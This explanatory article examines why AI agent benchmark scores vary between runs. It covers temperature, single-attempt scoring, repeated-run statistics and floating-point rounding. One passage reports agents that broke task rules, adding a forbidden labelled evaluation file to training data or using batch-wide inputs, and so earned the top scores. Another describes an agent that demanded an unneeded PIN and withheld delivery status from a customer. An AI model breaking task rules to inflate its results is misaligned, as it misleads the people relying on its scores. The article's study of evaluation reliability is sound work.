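# Reproducibility of AI agent benchmark results: temperature zero, unattended runs and single-attempt scores

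## What does an agent benchmark score claim, and what has to be fixed before it can be repeated?

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for measuring how well an AI agent can carry out work with tools. The agent consists of a language model and a program that lets the model act over many steps, such as by running commands, editing files, looking up a customer's order or filling in a web form. The score is the share of tasks that the agent completes. Developers report scores when they announce new models, researchers use them to show that a method works, and firms consult public rankings, called leaderboards, when they choose an agent to build on.

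Running an agent benchmark a second time often gives a different score. Language models usually generate text partly at random, small differences can grow over a long task, and the computers, websites and grading programs around the model have faults of their own. In response, benchmark designers commonly fix the setting that controls randomness (often at zero), let no person help or stop the agent, and count one attempt per task. How well these rules work depends on what counts as the same result.

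### From a bug report to a percentage

Suppose a benchmark includes a small software project whose calendar function wrongly rejects 29 February. The agent receives the project's files and a bug report, and must fix the fault. The agent's language model can only read and write text, so a surrounding program, the harness (also called a scaffold), opens files for it. The harness sends the model the bug report and a list of tools. When the model replies with a request such as "open calendar.py", the harness carries it out, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The environment is the files, installed libraries and operating system on which these commands act.

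After perhaps twenty such steps, the model reports that the job is finished, or a step or time limit stops it. A grader, here a script that runs tests the agent never saw, then marks the repair as a pass or a fail. An attempt is one try at one task, and its trajectory is the ordered record of everything the model wrote, every tool call and every result. (Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls these a "trial" and a "transcript" in its engineering guidance.) A run is one pass through all the tasks. If the agent repairs 40 of 100 projects, the run's score is 40%.

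"Model X scores 40%" is shorthand for the score of a whole system, of which the model is one part. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through a command line, concludes that the model, interface, harness, runtime and environment jointly shape what an agent does. A second team that has the model but not the harness therefore does not have the system that earned the score.

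### Next-token choice, temperature and pass@1

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a number *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and the decoding procedure turns these numbers into probabilities and draws one token. The temperature *T* enters in the conversion:

P(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

If there are only two possible tokens, with *z* = 2 and *z* = 1, the first has a probability of 73% at temperature 1. Its probability falls to 62% at temperature 2 and rises to 88% at 0.5. As *T* approaches zero, it approaches 100%. Because dividing by zero is undefined, software treats a temperature of zero as an instruction to take the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding. In practice, model outputs still vary at temperature zero, although greedy decoding should in theory remove all chance.

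A single different token matters more in an agent run than in a chatbot reply. If the model opens a different file at step three, everything it reads afterwards is different too, so two attempts at the calendar bug may end in two different repairs, or in one repair and one failure. The grader records only pass or fail, so very different trajectories can also get the same mark.

It helps to think of each task *i* as having some probability *p*ᵢ that a single attempt succeeds. The average of these probabilities over the *N* tasks is called pass@1:

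pass@1 = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *p*ᵢ

Nobody observes *p*ᵢ directly. One attempt at each task yields a 1 or a 0, and the average of these results across tasks is an estimate of pass@1. The estimate is correct on average over many runs but somewhat off in any one of them. So a published 40% is the result of one run, though most readers take it to describe what the agent tends to do.

### Three meanings of "the same result"

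The strictest aim is to reproduce the trajectory token for token. Engineers want this when they are tracing a fault, and auditors want it when they must reconstruct why an agent did something. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) treats exact agreement of traces as a diagnostic of computational stability and measures agreement on the final action separately. The two measures can differ widely, because agreement on the final action cannot fall below one divided by the number of possible final actions, while exact agreement of traces can fall to zero. Repeatability also doesn't show that an agent is useful. An agent that fails every task gets the same score on every run, and the same paper warns that stable outcomes are worthless if the agent applies one default to every case.

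A looser aim is to get the same score within a margin of error. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing, includes this margin in its definition, which requires another team to obtain the measurement "with stated precision" (quoted in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, 2025). Many agent scores are published without a stated precision, so if a rerun gives 42% where the paper gave 40%, nobody can say whether the rerun succeeded.

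The third aim is for another team, using its own machines and perhaps its own harness, to get the same ranking of agents. Buyers need this one most. The ranking might hold even if every score dropped five points for the new team, and two teams might each get very stable scores but disagree about which agent is better. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) sets out the ACM vocabulary, which distinguishes repeatability (same team, same setup), reproducibility (different team, same setup) and replicability (different team, different setup). Commercial models fit these categories badly because a provider may change the model between the two tests, leaving the second team with neither the original setup nor one it built independently.

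Disputes about agent scores concern different aims. Identical trajectories are at issue when people ask why a model at temperature zero still gives different answers. The score and its error are at issue when they ask how much scores vary between runs, what a single attempt can't show and how many runs a comparison needs. Faults in machines, websites and graders can affect both the score and the ranking. Human help, stopping rules and disclosure matter mainly for whether another team gets the same ranking, because two teams can easily handle them differently without noticing. The choice of temperature brings two aims into conflict, because the setting that makes trajectories most similar may not be the one at which people use the model.

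### Earlier failures to repeat results

The same problem appeared earlier in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns by trial and error, for example to make a simulated robot run. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times on one such task with identical settings, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). A reader told that the curves came from two different algorithms would have concluded that one was better.

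Results also depended on the code, as three public implementations of the same algorithm, with the same network and settings, earned average rewards of about 1,939, 834 and 205 on that task. Henderson and colleagues also noted that papers commonly averaged fewer than five runs or reported only the best few of a larger number. They recommended many runs with different seeds, significance tests and full disclosure of settings. A follow-up, *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), examined each source of randomness separately instead of changing the seed and observing their combined effect.

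Each run in those experiments trained a new network, whereas a benchmark for language-model agents repeats only the test and leaves the model unchanged. The results were still no better in *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which first circulated in 2024. The study reran published agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and examined agents on WebArena, 812 tasks on copies of websites such as Reddit and GitLab. The HumanEval agents LATS, LDB and Reflexion all test and revise their own code. The comparison in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) gives the percentage of problems each agent solved. The models or agents behind each one are in brackets, with the code writer before the debugger where there are two.

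| Agent | Published score | Mean of five reruns | Lowest and highest rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATS (GPT-4) | 94.4 | 88.0 | 82.3–91.5 |
| LATS (GPT-3.5) | 83.8 | 80.4 | 78.7–83.5 |
| LDB (GPT-4, GPT-3.5) | 89.6 | 91.0 | 89.0–92.1 |
| LDB (Reflexion, GPT-3.5) | 95.1 | 88.9 | 86.6–91.5 |
| LDB (GPT-3.5) | 82.9 | 80.2 | 78.7–82.9 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 91.0 | 87.8 | 86.0–90.9 |
| GPT-4 alone, no agent | 75.0 | 89.6 | 87.8–90.9 |

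Four of the six published agent scores are higher than the best of five reruns, though one is higher by only a tenth of a point. The discrepancy in the last row is more serious. In the published figures, adding LDB's debugger to GPT-4 raised accuracy by almost 15 points, from 75.0% to 89.6%. In the reruns it raised accuracy by only 1.4 points, because GPT-4 alone scored much higher than in the paper.

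Sampling luck explains only part of this. The LATS evaluation left out four problems and checked some solutions against only a subset of the tests, which alone added about 3 points. The Reflexion evaluation left out three problems. One LDB result used programs written by GPT-4, although the paper named GPT-3.5. On WebArena, the Reddit copy limits how often a user may post, so tasks that succeed on their own fail when run in close succession. This affected 30 of the 129 Reddit tasks for an agent called STeP, and in at least one logged case the agent gave up at the limit but the evaluation recorded a success. Kapoor and colleagues put most of the blame on missing standards: evaluation scripts that did not suit every agent, and benchmarks designed for plain language models. Cost also played a part, because at a limit of $4 per task, one run over the more than 2,000 tasks of the software benchmark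 SWE-bench could cost over $8,000, and few teams will pay for five runs to get an error bar.

### Three rules and the threats behind them

Fixing the temperature guards against sampling luck. If the model samples each token at random, a team may publish a good score because of lucky samples, and two teams that use different temperatures are not testing quite the same agent. A temperature of zero is meant to remove this randomness.

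In an unattended run, nobody helps, corrects, restarts or stops the agent, and only rules fixed beforehand end the run. This prevents hidden human skill from affecting the score. Kapoor and colleagues point out that with a person in the loop, accuracy depends on that person's ability as well as on the system. They cite an experiment in which simple feedback took GPT-4 from 0% to over 86% on hard programming problems. They take this as evidence that tests without people may understate how useful agents are. But a score with unrecorded help is hard for anyone else to repeat, even if it better reflects real use.

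The single-attempt rule guards against picking the best of several tries. Kapoor and colleagues showed how easily retries can raise a score. They gave GPT-4 a HumanEval problem and, if its code failed the example tests in the problem statement, asked again, up to five times, at temperature zero. Accuracy rose from 89.6% to 92.0%. It reached 93.2% when they raised the temperature a little on later tries, and no elaborate agent was significantly better.

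These rules partly conflict. Counting one attempt per task stops a team from choosing among attempts, but any randomness that remains at temperature zero then directly affects the score. A team can also still make five complete runs and publish the best one, unless it has to state how many runs it made.

### A protocol that uses all three

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, October 2026) describes such a protocol. The benchmark, from the software company Salesforce, has 555 customer relationship management tasks involving refunds, transfers, appointments and support cases. Each attempt starts from a fresh copy of the business records and passes only if it meets every check for the task. One attempt failed because the agent ran a customer's checkout twice, leaving 310 loyalty points instead of 155, even though it replied correctly and made every required call.

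Each agent gets one attempt per task, with a fixed seed for the test framework and a temperature of 0 "where supported", so some models presumably run at their provider's own setting. No person takes part in the conversation. A second language model, also at temperature 0, plays the customer and writes each message in response to what the agent has just said. An attempt ends when the simulated customer stops it or when it reaches 30 turns or 1,200 seconds. Each agent step is limited to 240 seconds.

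The protocol also settles which failures count. If *G* is the set of tasks with a valid grade and *Y*ᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score is

Σ *Y*ᵢ over *G*, divided by the number of tasks in *G*.

Failures caused by the agent, such as a call to a tool that does not exist, stay in *G* as zeros. Infrastructure errors, such as a crash of the grading service, are excluded from it. Excluding tasks can raise the score noticeably, since 450 successes are 81.1% of 555 tasks but 84.1% if a team excludes 20 of them. Banerjee and colleagues therefore report how many tasks were graded, which was all 555 for each of the sixteen systems in the main comparison.

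A timeout counts against the agent only after a person has verified that the agent was making no progress. An earlier run with the model Grok 4.6, under a 600-second limit, shows why this check is needed. The simulated customer wanted to know the status of an order. The agent asked for a PIN it didn't need, the customer made one up, and the agent submitted it 18 times before time ran out, with every attempt rejected. During the run, the agent also looked up the order and found that it had been delivered, but it never told the customer. The agent and the simulated customer were both at fault, so a rule that must assign the failure to one of them will sometimes be arbitrary.

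The main ranking uses one run per system. Gemini 3.8 Flash came first with 464 successes (83.6%) and Claude Opus 5 second with 459. Banerjee and colleagues then evaluated all sixteen systems twice more. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed first both times and averaged 85.5%, and Claude Opus 5 stayed second, once in a tie, and averaged 83.3%. Rank correlations between pairs of runs ranged from 0.87 to 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. The standard deviation of each system's score over its three runs was between 0.5 and 2.1 points.

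That agreement is fairly good, but not close enough to rank the top models reliably. Gemini's total rose by 16 tasks between its first and second runs, as large as the gap between first and eighth place in the original ranking. GPT-5.5 moved from joint fifth to joint second and then third. Results on individual tasks were less steady than the totals. Gemini passed 480 tasks in both its second and third runs, yet 30 tasks changed their result, 15 in each direction. Temperature zero and a fixed seed therefore reproduced the scores to within a few points, but not the outcome of every task, let alone the trajectories. One team made all three runs, so it is still unknown whether the ranking would hold if another team repeated them.

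## How much do scores move when the same agent is run again?

Total scores on CRM-Agent-Bench typically moved by a point or two when the same team repeated the test, but three runs give only a rough idea of the usual spread. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) made 120 runs to measure the spread on SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark has 500 issues from software projects on GitHub, and an agent has to change the code so that automated tests pass.

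### 120 runs of one benchmark

The experiment paired three models with two harnesses, making six agents. Qwen3-32B is a mid-sized model that many researchers use, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it with further training for coding agents, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model from the French company Mistral. Bjarnason and colleagues wrote one minimal harness, nano-agent, themselves so that no model could have been trained with it. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview was trained to code in it. Each agent made ten runs at the temperature its model's developers recommend and ten at temperature zero, with every other setting unchanged, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

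The table shows the average score at the recommended temperature and the run-to-run standard deviation, which is how far a single run's score typically falls from the average. Scores are percentages, and standard deviations are in percentage points.

| Model | Harness | Average score | Standard deviation, recommended temperature | Standard deviation, temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
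| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent scored between 28.8% and 32.4% at its recommended temperature, and Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym scored between 21.4% and 26.4%. These ranges depend on the number of runs, since another run can widen them but not narrow them. The standard deviation doesn't have this problem, and its median across the twelve configurations was about 1.5 points.

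If a developer runs such an agent twice without changing anything, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.5, or about 2.1 points. If scores are normally distributed (a statistical test found no clear departure from normality in eleven of the twelve configurations), the two scores will differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time and by more than 3 points about one time in six. Bjarnason and colleagues point out that many papers report improvements of this size based on a single run.

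Even ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the measured value is 1.5 points, the true value could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 2.7, so most differences between the rows of the table are too small to interpret, including the slightly higher figures at temperature zero. It is much more certain that the standard deviation is roughly one to two points on 500 tasks, for agents that solve between a sixth and two thirds of them. This range was seen on more than one kind of server, since the Qwen and DeepSWE models ran on graphics processors that the team controlled and Devstral-2 ran on Mistral's own service.

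Beside the effect of the harness, this variation is small. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% with nano-agent and 34.9% with R2E-Gym, a gap of nearly twenty standard deviations. (R2E-Gym stops an attempt after 100 tool calls and nano-agent after 500, which may account for part of it.)

### Token 94

Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of trajectories from runs with identical setups, token by token, to find where they first differed. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median pair first differed at the fifth token at temperature 1.0 and at the 56th at temperature zero. The trajectories typically diverged within the first 1% of their length, before the agent had done anything to the code.

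Qwen3-32B with nano-agent made two attempts, both at temperature zero, at a task involving Django, a toolkit for building websites. The task asks for a small addition to Django's Paginator class, which divides a long list into pages, so that a programmer can loop over those pages directly. Both attempts began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning, in which the model restated the request and decided to find the Paginator class. At token 94, one attempt continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code".

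The two phrases mean much the same, but the attempts had different results. In the attempt that began with "search", the agent looked inside a single file whose location it had assumed, then put the new method in the wrong place, which caused a Python syntax error, and the tests failed. In the attempt that began with "check", it searched the whole directory, examined the structure of the code more carefully, and put the method in the right place, and the tests passed.

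The model computes each new token's probabilities from all the text so far, so a changed word alters the probabilities of everything after it. Once this had led to different searches, the two attempts also had different evidence. From then on, even a deterministic model would have continued differently. Because an attempt's length is limited, an agent that spends fifty steps on a dead end may have too few left to recover.

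Attempts that diverge early can still get the same score, though, because different sequences of steps can all produce a working repair or all fail. DeepSWE-preview's attempts diverged about fifty tokens later at temperature zero, but the standard deviation of its scores with nano-agent was 1.0 points at both temperatures.

### Why totals are steadier than tasks

As before, let *p*ᵢ be the probability that an attempt at task *i* succeeds. If the results of different tasks are independent, the variance of the whole score, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

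Var(score) = (1/*N*²) Σᵢ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)

A task adds the most to this sum, 0.25, when the agent solves it half the time, and nothing when the agent always or never solves it. All the variation therefore comes from tasks that the agent solves only some of the time, and much of it cancels because in a given run the agent solves some of these tasks and fails others.

The formula can also estimate how many task results change between runs when the total barely moves. On 500 tasks, a standard deviation of 1.5 points is 7.5 tasks, so the sum of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) must be 7.5², or about 56. Two attempts at a task disagree with probability 2*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), since either attempt may be the one that succeeds. Two runs should therefore disagree on about 112 tasks, more than a fifth of the benchmark, while the total typically differs from its average by seven or eight tasks. On CRM-Agent-Bench, 30 tasks changed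 their result between two runs with equal totals.

Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) counted how many results changed when they ran the same model five times on *AgentLens*, a benchmark for coding assistants. It has 16 scenarios, each in two versions, one with a neutral simulated user and one with an irritable one. They chose the model GLM-5.1 because it was good enough to finish many scenarios and unsteady enough to reveal variation. Of the 32 scenario versions, 15 passed the automated checks in every run, one failed in every run, and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. Yet the overall score, which averaged 67.3 out of 100, had a standard deviation of only 0.94.

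Cancellation only partly explains why the overall score moves so little. The score is the average of six numbers, which are the pass rate on the automated checks and five grades from a language model that reads the trajectory. The grades move less than the pass rate, and Podivilov and colleagues attribute 60.5% of the variance to the automated checks. Based on the pass counts they give, the pass rate alone would have an estimated standard deviation of about 6 points, or two attempts out of 32. An ordinary pass-or-fail benchmark built from the same scenarios would look far less stable than the figure of 0.94 suggests. The variation affects half the benchmark, although they describe it as confined to a small set of unstable points.

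The figure of 0.94 also covers only repeats on one server. When the team used GLM-5.1 through an outside provider instead of running it themselves, it scored 60.6 in a single run, about seven standard deviations lower.

Scores also vary between runs on benchmarks that give partial credit. In *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents work through a browser in 23 business applications and earn points for each checkpoint they reach. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted a task about an employee's grievance three times, with the software restored to the same state before each attempt, and scored 0.214, 0.679 and 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the best attempt it completed the personnel records, the expenses and the follow-up tasks, and failed only in the ticketing application. On an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70, and Doubao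 Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 every time.

Shi and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so they show how much scores can vary between runs but not how much they usually do. The benchmark's stricter measure would not show this variation, because it counts a task as complete only if the agent reaches every checkpoint, and all of these attempts fail that test.

*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' scores varied much more on single tasks than in total. In each of its 32 tasks, an agent has up to eight hours to make a scientific program run faster. A correct program earns the percentage of running time it saves, so one that runs twice as fast earns 50%. Eight agents attempted every task three times on the first version of the benchmark. An agent's reward on one task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average, but the standard deviation of its total over three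 rounds was only 0.6 to 3.9 points. Averaging 32 independent tasks should shrink the spread by a factor of √32, about 5.7, which would give 1.2 to 2.3 points. The observed range is wider, which is unsurprising because three rounds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

These totals still varied noticeably between rounds. Tencent's Hy4-Preview, for example, scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2%. The ranking was more stable, with the same agents first, second and last each time and only adjacent agents in the middle swapping places. The agents' averages ranged from 12% to 36%, so a few points of noise had little effect on the order.

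For a revised version of the benchmark, Liu and colleagues tried to separate the agent's variation from the measurement's. They took the 96 finished programs from three runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and scored each one twice more without calling the model again. The total score varied with a standard deviation of 1.45 points, compared with 2.48 points between the three original runs. Three programs changed between correct and incorrect even though their code was the same. These figures suggest that measurement accounts for about a third of the variance between runs, but the estimate is very imprecise. With only three runs, the 95% interval for that ratio is 0.07 to 3.30.

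### Fifty-two runs of one job

A company that wants an agent for one particular job has only one task, so differences between runs can't cancel out across tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied this situation in *Identical Runs, Different Results* by repeating a single machine-learning job hundreds of times.

The agent receives a working program that predicts whether a US airline flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and has to improve it. It may edit the training code and run up to 40 experiments. The researchers then test the finished program on a million flights that the agent never saw. The score is the probability that the program gives a late flight a higher predicted chance of delay than an on-time one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1. The original program scores 0.7148. In the main study, three harnesses (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) were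 each paired with two models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash), and each of the six pairings ran the task 52 times, for 312 runs in all.

Excluding ten runs that broke the rules, every run improved on the original. The six pairings of model and harness had average scores between 0.7361 and 0.7456, a range of 0.0095. The standard deviation between runs of a typical pairing was larger, at 0.0107. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared harnesses on the same model using the average of three runs each, the weaker pairing came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws, compared with 50% by chance.

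Very little of this spread comes from the measurement. Scoring on a million test flights has an error of about 0.0005, and retraining a finished program changed its score by about 0.0002. The rest comes from the agents' choices and from the model service, whose operators may have changed something during the two days of runs.

Enough repeated runs did reveal real differences between models. In a follow-up, the larger model GLM-5.3 beat GLM-5.3 Flash by 0.0091 on average, a gap of seven standard errors, which is very unlikely to be luck. A buyer who ran each model only once would still have picked the smaller one 28% of the time.

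If a benchmark averaged a hundred independent jobs with the same spread, its standard deviation would be a tenth as large, and differences between pairings would be much easier to see. The study also covers only one job with one kind of data. When the finished programs were tested on flights from the following year, they kept only a third of their improvement, and the spread between runs halved. Some of the difference between good and bad runs therefore came from how well each program happened to suit the original year.

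In five of the ten runs that broke the rules, the agent added a labelled evaluation file to its training data, although the rules allowed using it only to check progress. In the other five, the finished program computed some of its inputs from the whole batch of flights it had to score, so each prediction depended on the other flights in the batch. None of the ten runs had access to the hidden flights, but they included the seven highest of all 312 scores. Excluding the ten runs lowers the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 and the typical standard deviation from 0.0133 to 0.0107.

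Excluding the rule-breaking runs barely changed the averages, but the pairings were so close that it changed their order. Without those runs, pi with DeepSeek replaces Hermes with DeepSeek in first place, and Hermes with GLM-5.3 Flash, which broke the rules in five of its 52 runs, drops from third to fifth. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka make no claim about intent, but their result means that a team that publishes its best run is more likely to publish one that broke the rules. A second team that enforces those rules will then be unable to match it.

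### Scores close to the maximum

Some agents' scores hardly vary on most tasks. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer with mouse and keyboard. They used the model's low reasoning effort setting, which makes it think only briefly before acting. It averaged 90.8% over the five runs, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and its score was identical every time on 48 of the 50 tasks.

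The agent was steady, but its standard deviation of 1.8 points equals the highest value that Bjarnason and colleagues found, because this benchmark has far fewer tasks. Four of the five runs scored 91.6% and one scored 87.6%, so two tasks that failed in the same run produced the entire spread. Each task is worth 2 points here and only 0.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, so a standard deviation means little without the number of tasks.

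Astra's scores were steady even though its methods varied between runs. When asked to tidy a column of film titles in a spreadsheet, it earned full marks in all five runs but took seven, six, five, six and two batches of actions. In the longest run it typed formulas for successive rows, and in the shortest it selected the whole column and filled it with one formula.

Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) report an even smaller spread in *VISTA*. VISTA is a harness that stores every image an agent has seen and lets the model look at any of them again. They tested it on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, whose rules the agent has to work out by playing. Three runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.00, 98.90 and 99.23, an average of 99.04 with a standard deviation of 0.17.

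The scoring method leaves little room for high scores to vary between runs. It compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number that first-time human players need, and caps the score for each game at 100. An agent that comfortably beats the human players can therefore take many more actions in one run than in another without losing a point. In the run that scored 99.00, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 100 on 24 of the 25 games and 75 on the other.

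VISTA's scores varied more on benchmarks where they were further from the maximum. It completed 64.7%, 64.7% and 60.6% of GameWorld's 170 browser-game tasks, a standard deviation of 2.4 points. On 39 visual puzzles from BabyVision, it scored 61.5%, 61.5% and 66.7%, a standard deviation of 3.0 points. Its scores on ARC-AGI-3 were therefore stable more because they were near the maximum than because the system is consistent in general.

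### Do longer tasks vary more?

Bjarnason and colleagues argue that scores should vary more on longer tasks, because an early difference has more time to grow. Shi and colleagues likewise write that variation is greatest on complex tasks with several applications, where an agent has more chances to go wrong. Both arguments are plausible but remain conjectures, since neither team gives figures for how the spread changes with task length. Bjarnason and colleagues leave longer tasks to future work.

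The other repeat runs allow only rough comparisons, which do not agree. In VISTA, GPT-5.6 Sol's score hardly moved on ARC-AGI-3, where it took about 365 actions per game, but moved by about five points on BabyVision, where each puzzle is a question about one still picture. The ceiling on ARC-AGI-3 scores makes that benchmark a poor test of the claim, which these results would otherwise seem to contradict.

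GameWorld and BabyVision are fairer to compare because the system scored about 63% on both. A GameWorld task can take up to 100 actions. The standard deviation across runs was 2.4 points on GameWorld and 3.0 on BabyVision's puzzles, but GameWorld's would be about 4.9 if it had only 39 tasks, as BabyVision does. This favours the claim, but each benchmark was run only three times, so the difference could easily be chance.

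GPT-6 Astra spent about 90 seconds on each OSWorld task and had up to eight hours for each Accelerate Bench task. Adjusted to 50 tasks, the standard deviation of its score on Accelerate Bench would be about 2.0 points, hardly more than the 1.8 on OSWorld. This comparison is also confounded, because the model used more reasoning effort on Accelerate Bench and the two benchmarks award credit differently.

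Run-to-run variation may also fall once tasks become long enough. An agent that gets each step right with probability 0.99, and fails the whole task after a single mistake, would complete 90% of ten-step tasks, 50% of 69-step tasks and 5% of 300-step tasks. The variance of its pass-or-fail result, *p*(1 − *p*), would be 0.09, 0.25 and 0.05 respectively. Its results would therefore vary most on tasks long enough that it fails about half of them, and less on longer tasks. Real agents can often correct a mistake, so these numbers are only illustrative.

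SaaS-Bench seems to be past that peak. Most of its tasks take more than 100 steps, and no model completes more than 3.8% of them. The number of tasks an agent completes should therefore vary very little between runs, even though an agent's partial score on one task ranged from 0.000 to 0.679. Isolating the effect of length would require comparing short and long tasks that the same agent solves equally often, with many attempts at each.

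## Why does a model at temperature zero still give different answers?

Attempts at the same SWE-bench Verified task diverged even at temperature zero, where the decoder makes no random choice. The variation must therefore come from the scores the model computes for each possible next token. The computer rounds its results throughout that calculation, and on most servers the rounding depends on how many other requests the machine is processing at the same time.

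### Three candidate tokens

The decoder turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which is the temperature formula from the first section. For three candidate tokens with scores *z*₁, *z*₂ and *z*₃, dividing its top and bottom by exp(*z*₁/*T*) shows that only the gaps between the scores matter:

P(token 1) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(*z*₁ − *z*₂)/*T*) + exp(−(*z*₁ − *z*₃)/*T*)]

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on randomness in agents, use the example of a customer-support agent that is about to choose its next action. Looking up the order has a score of 2.5, escalating the case 1.35 and asking a question 1.0. (They treat each action as a single token and include a fourth, unlikely one.) With these three candidates, the probabilities are:

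| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.1% | 27.7% | 23.2% |
| 1 | 64.9% | 20.6% | 14.5% |
| 0.5 | 87.0% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 99.999% | 0.001% | 0.00003% |

The gaps here are 1.15 and 1.5. As *T* shrinks, the gaps divided by *T* grow without limit, both exponentials in the formula approach 0, and the leading token's probability approaches 1. If two tokens tie for first place, each one's probability approaches 50% instead, but greedy decoding software breaks ties by a fixed rule, typically by taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary. Greedy decoding therefore always picks the same token when given the same scores.

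But a greedy decoder always picks the token with the highest score, whether it leads by 0.0001 or by 1.15. If one score shifts by 0.001, the agent in the example will still look up the order, but the same shift may reverse a lead of 0.0001. At temperature 1, it would change a token's probability by at most about 0.03 percentage points.

### Adding the same numbers in a different order

Rounding produces such shifts. Computers store most fractions approximately, and language models often run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only seven binary digits of the fraction. FP16, also 16 bits, keeps ten, and the 32-bit FP32 keeps 23. The next number above 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078.

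Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The exact total is 1.0043 in any order, but the BF16 number format has no values between 1 and 1.0078, so a computer using it has to round. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is just over halfway to 1.0078 and rounds up. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

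In FP32, these three numbers have the same total in both orders. Higher precision makes such discrepancies smaller but doesn't eliminate them. Even in FP32, the order in which a computer adds 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 affects the last digits of the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives a more extreme example, in which eight numbers whose true sum is zero produced 102 different totals when added in 10,000 random orders.

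A model's scores for the next token come from a great many sums. For every token in the vocabulary, the last step alone multiplies two long lists of numbers pair by pair and adds up the products. Yuan and colleagues compared two greedy answers to the same question at the point where they diverged. In one, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model wrote "have".

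By the softmax formula, "know" leads in the first answer by a score gap of ln(49.75/43.91), or 0.125. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are also 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step can erase the lead when the scores are in that range.

Most token probabilities barely change when a model runs the same prompt again. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts 50 times alongside varying sets of other prompts, using four models and four kinds of processor. They recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%. Nearly all the variation was in tokens with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9.

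The softmax function explains this pattern. If a token's score changes by a small amount δ, its probability *p* at temperature 1 changes by about *p*(1 − *p*)δ, which is 0.25δ when *p* is 0.5 but only 0.01δ when *p* is 0.99. When a model is halfway through spelling a long word, one token is far more probable than the rest, and rounding will not change which one it picks. Rounding can much more easily change the choice between two equally good ways to start a sentence.

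The disturbance was similar in size for all four models and for versions of Google's Gemma 3 from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues conclude that if one model's answers are less repeatable than another's, it is probably because it writes longer answers or has more close choices to make.

### How other people's requests change the sum

Thinking Machines Lab found that the graphics processor (GPU) operations that language models normally use to generate text add numbers in the same order whenever they run on the same input. A GPU that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times gets exactly the same result every time, down to the last bit. Some other GPU operations add up the results from parallel cores in whatever order the cores finish. This is a popular explanation for why the order of addition varies between runs of a model, but models don't normally generate text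 with those operations, so the variation has another cause.

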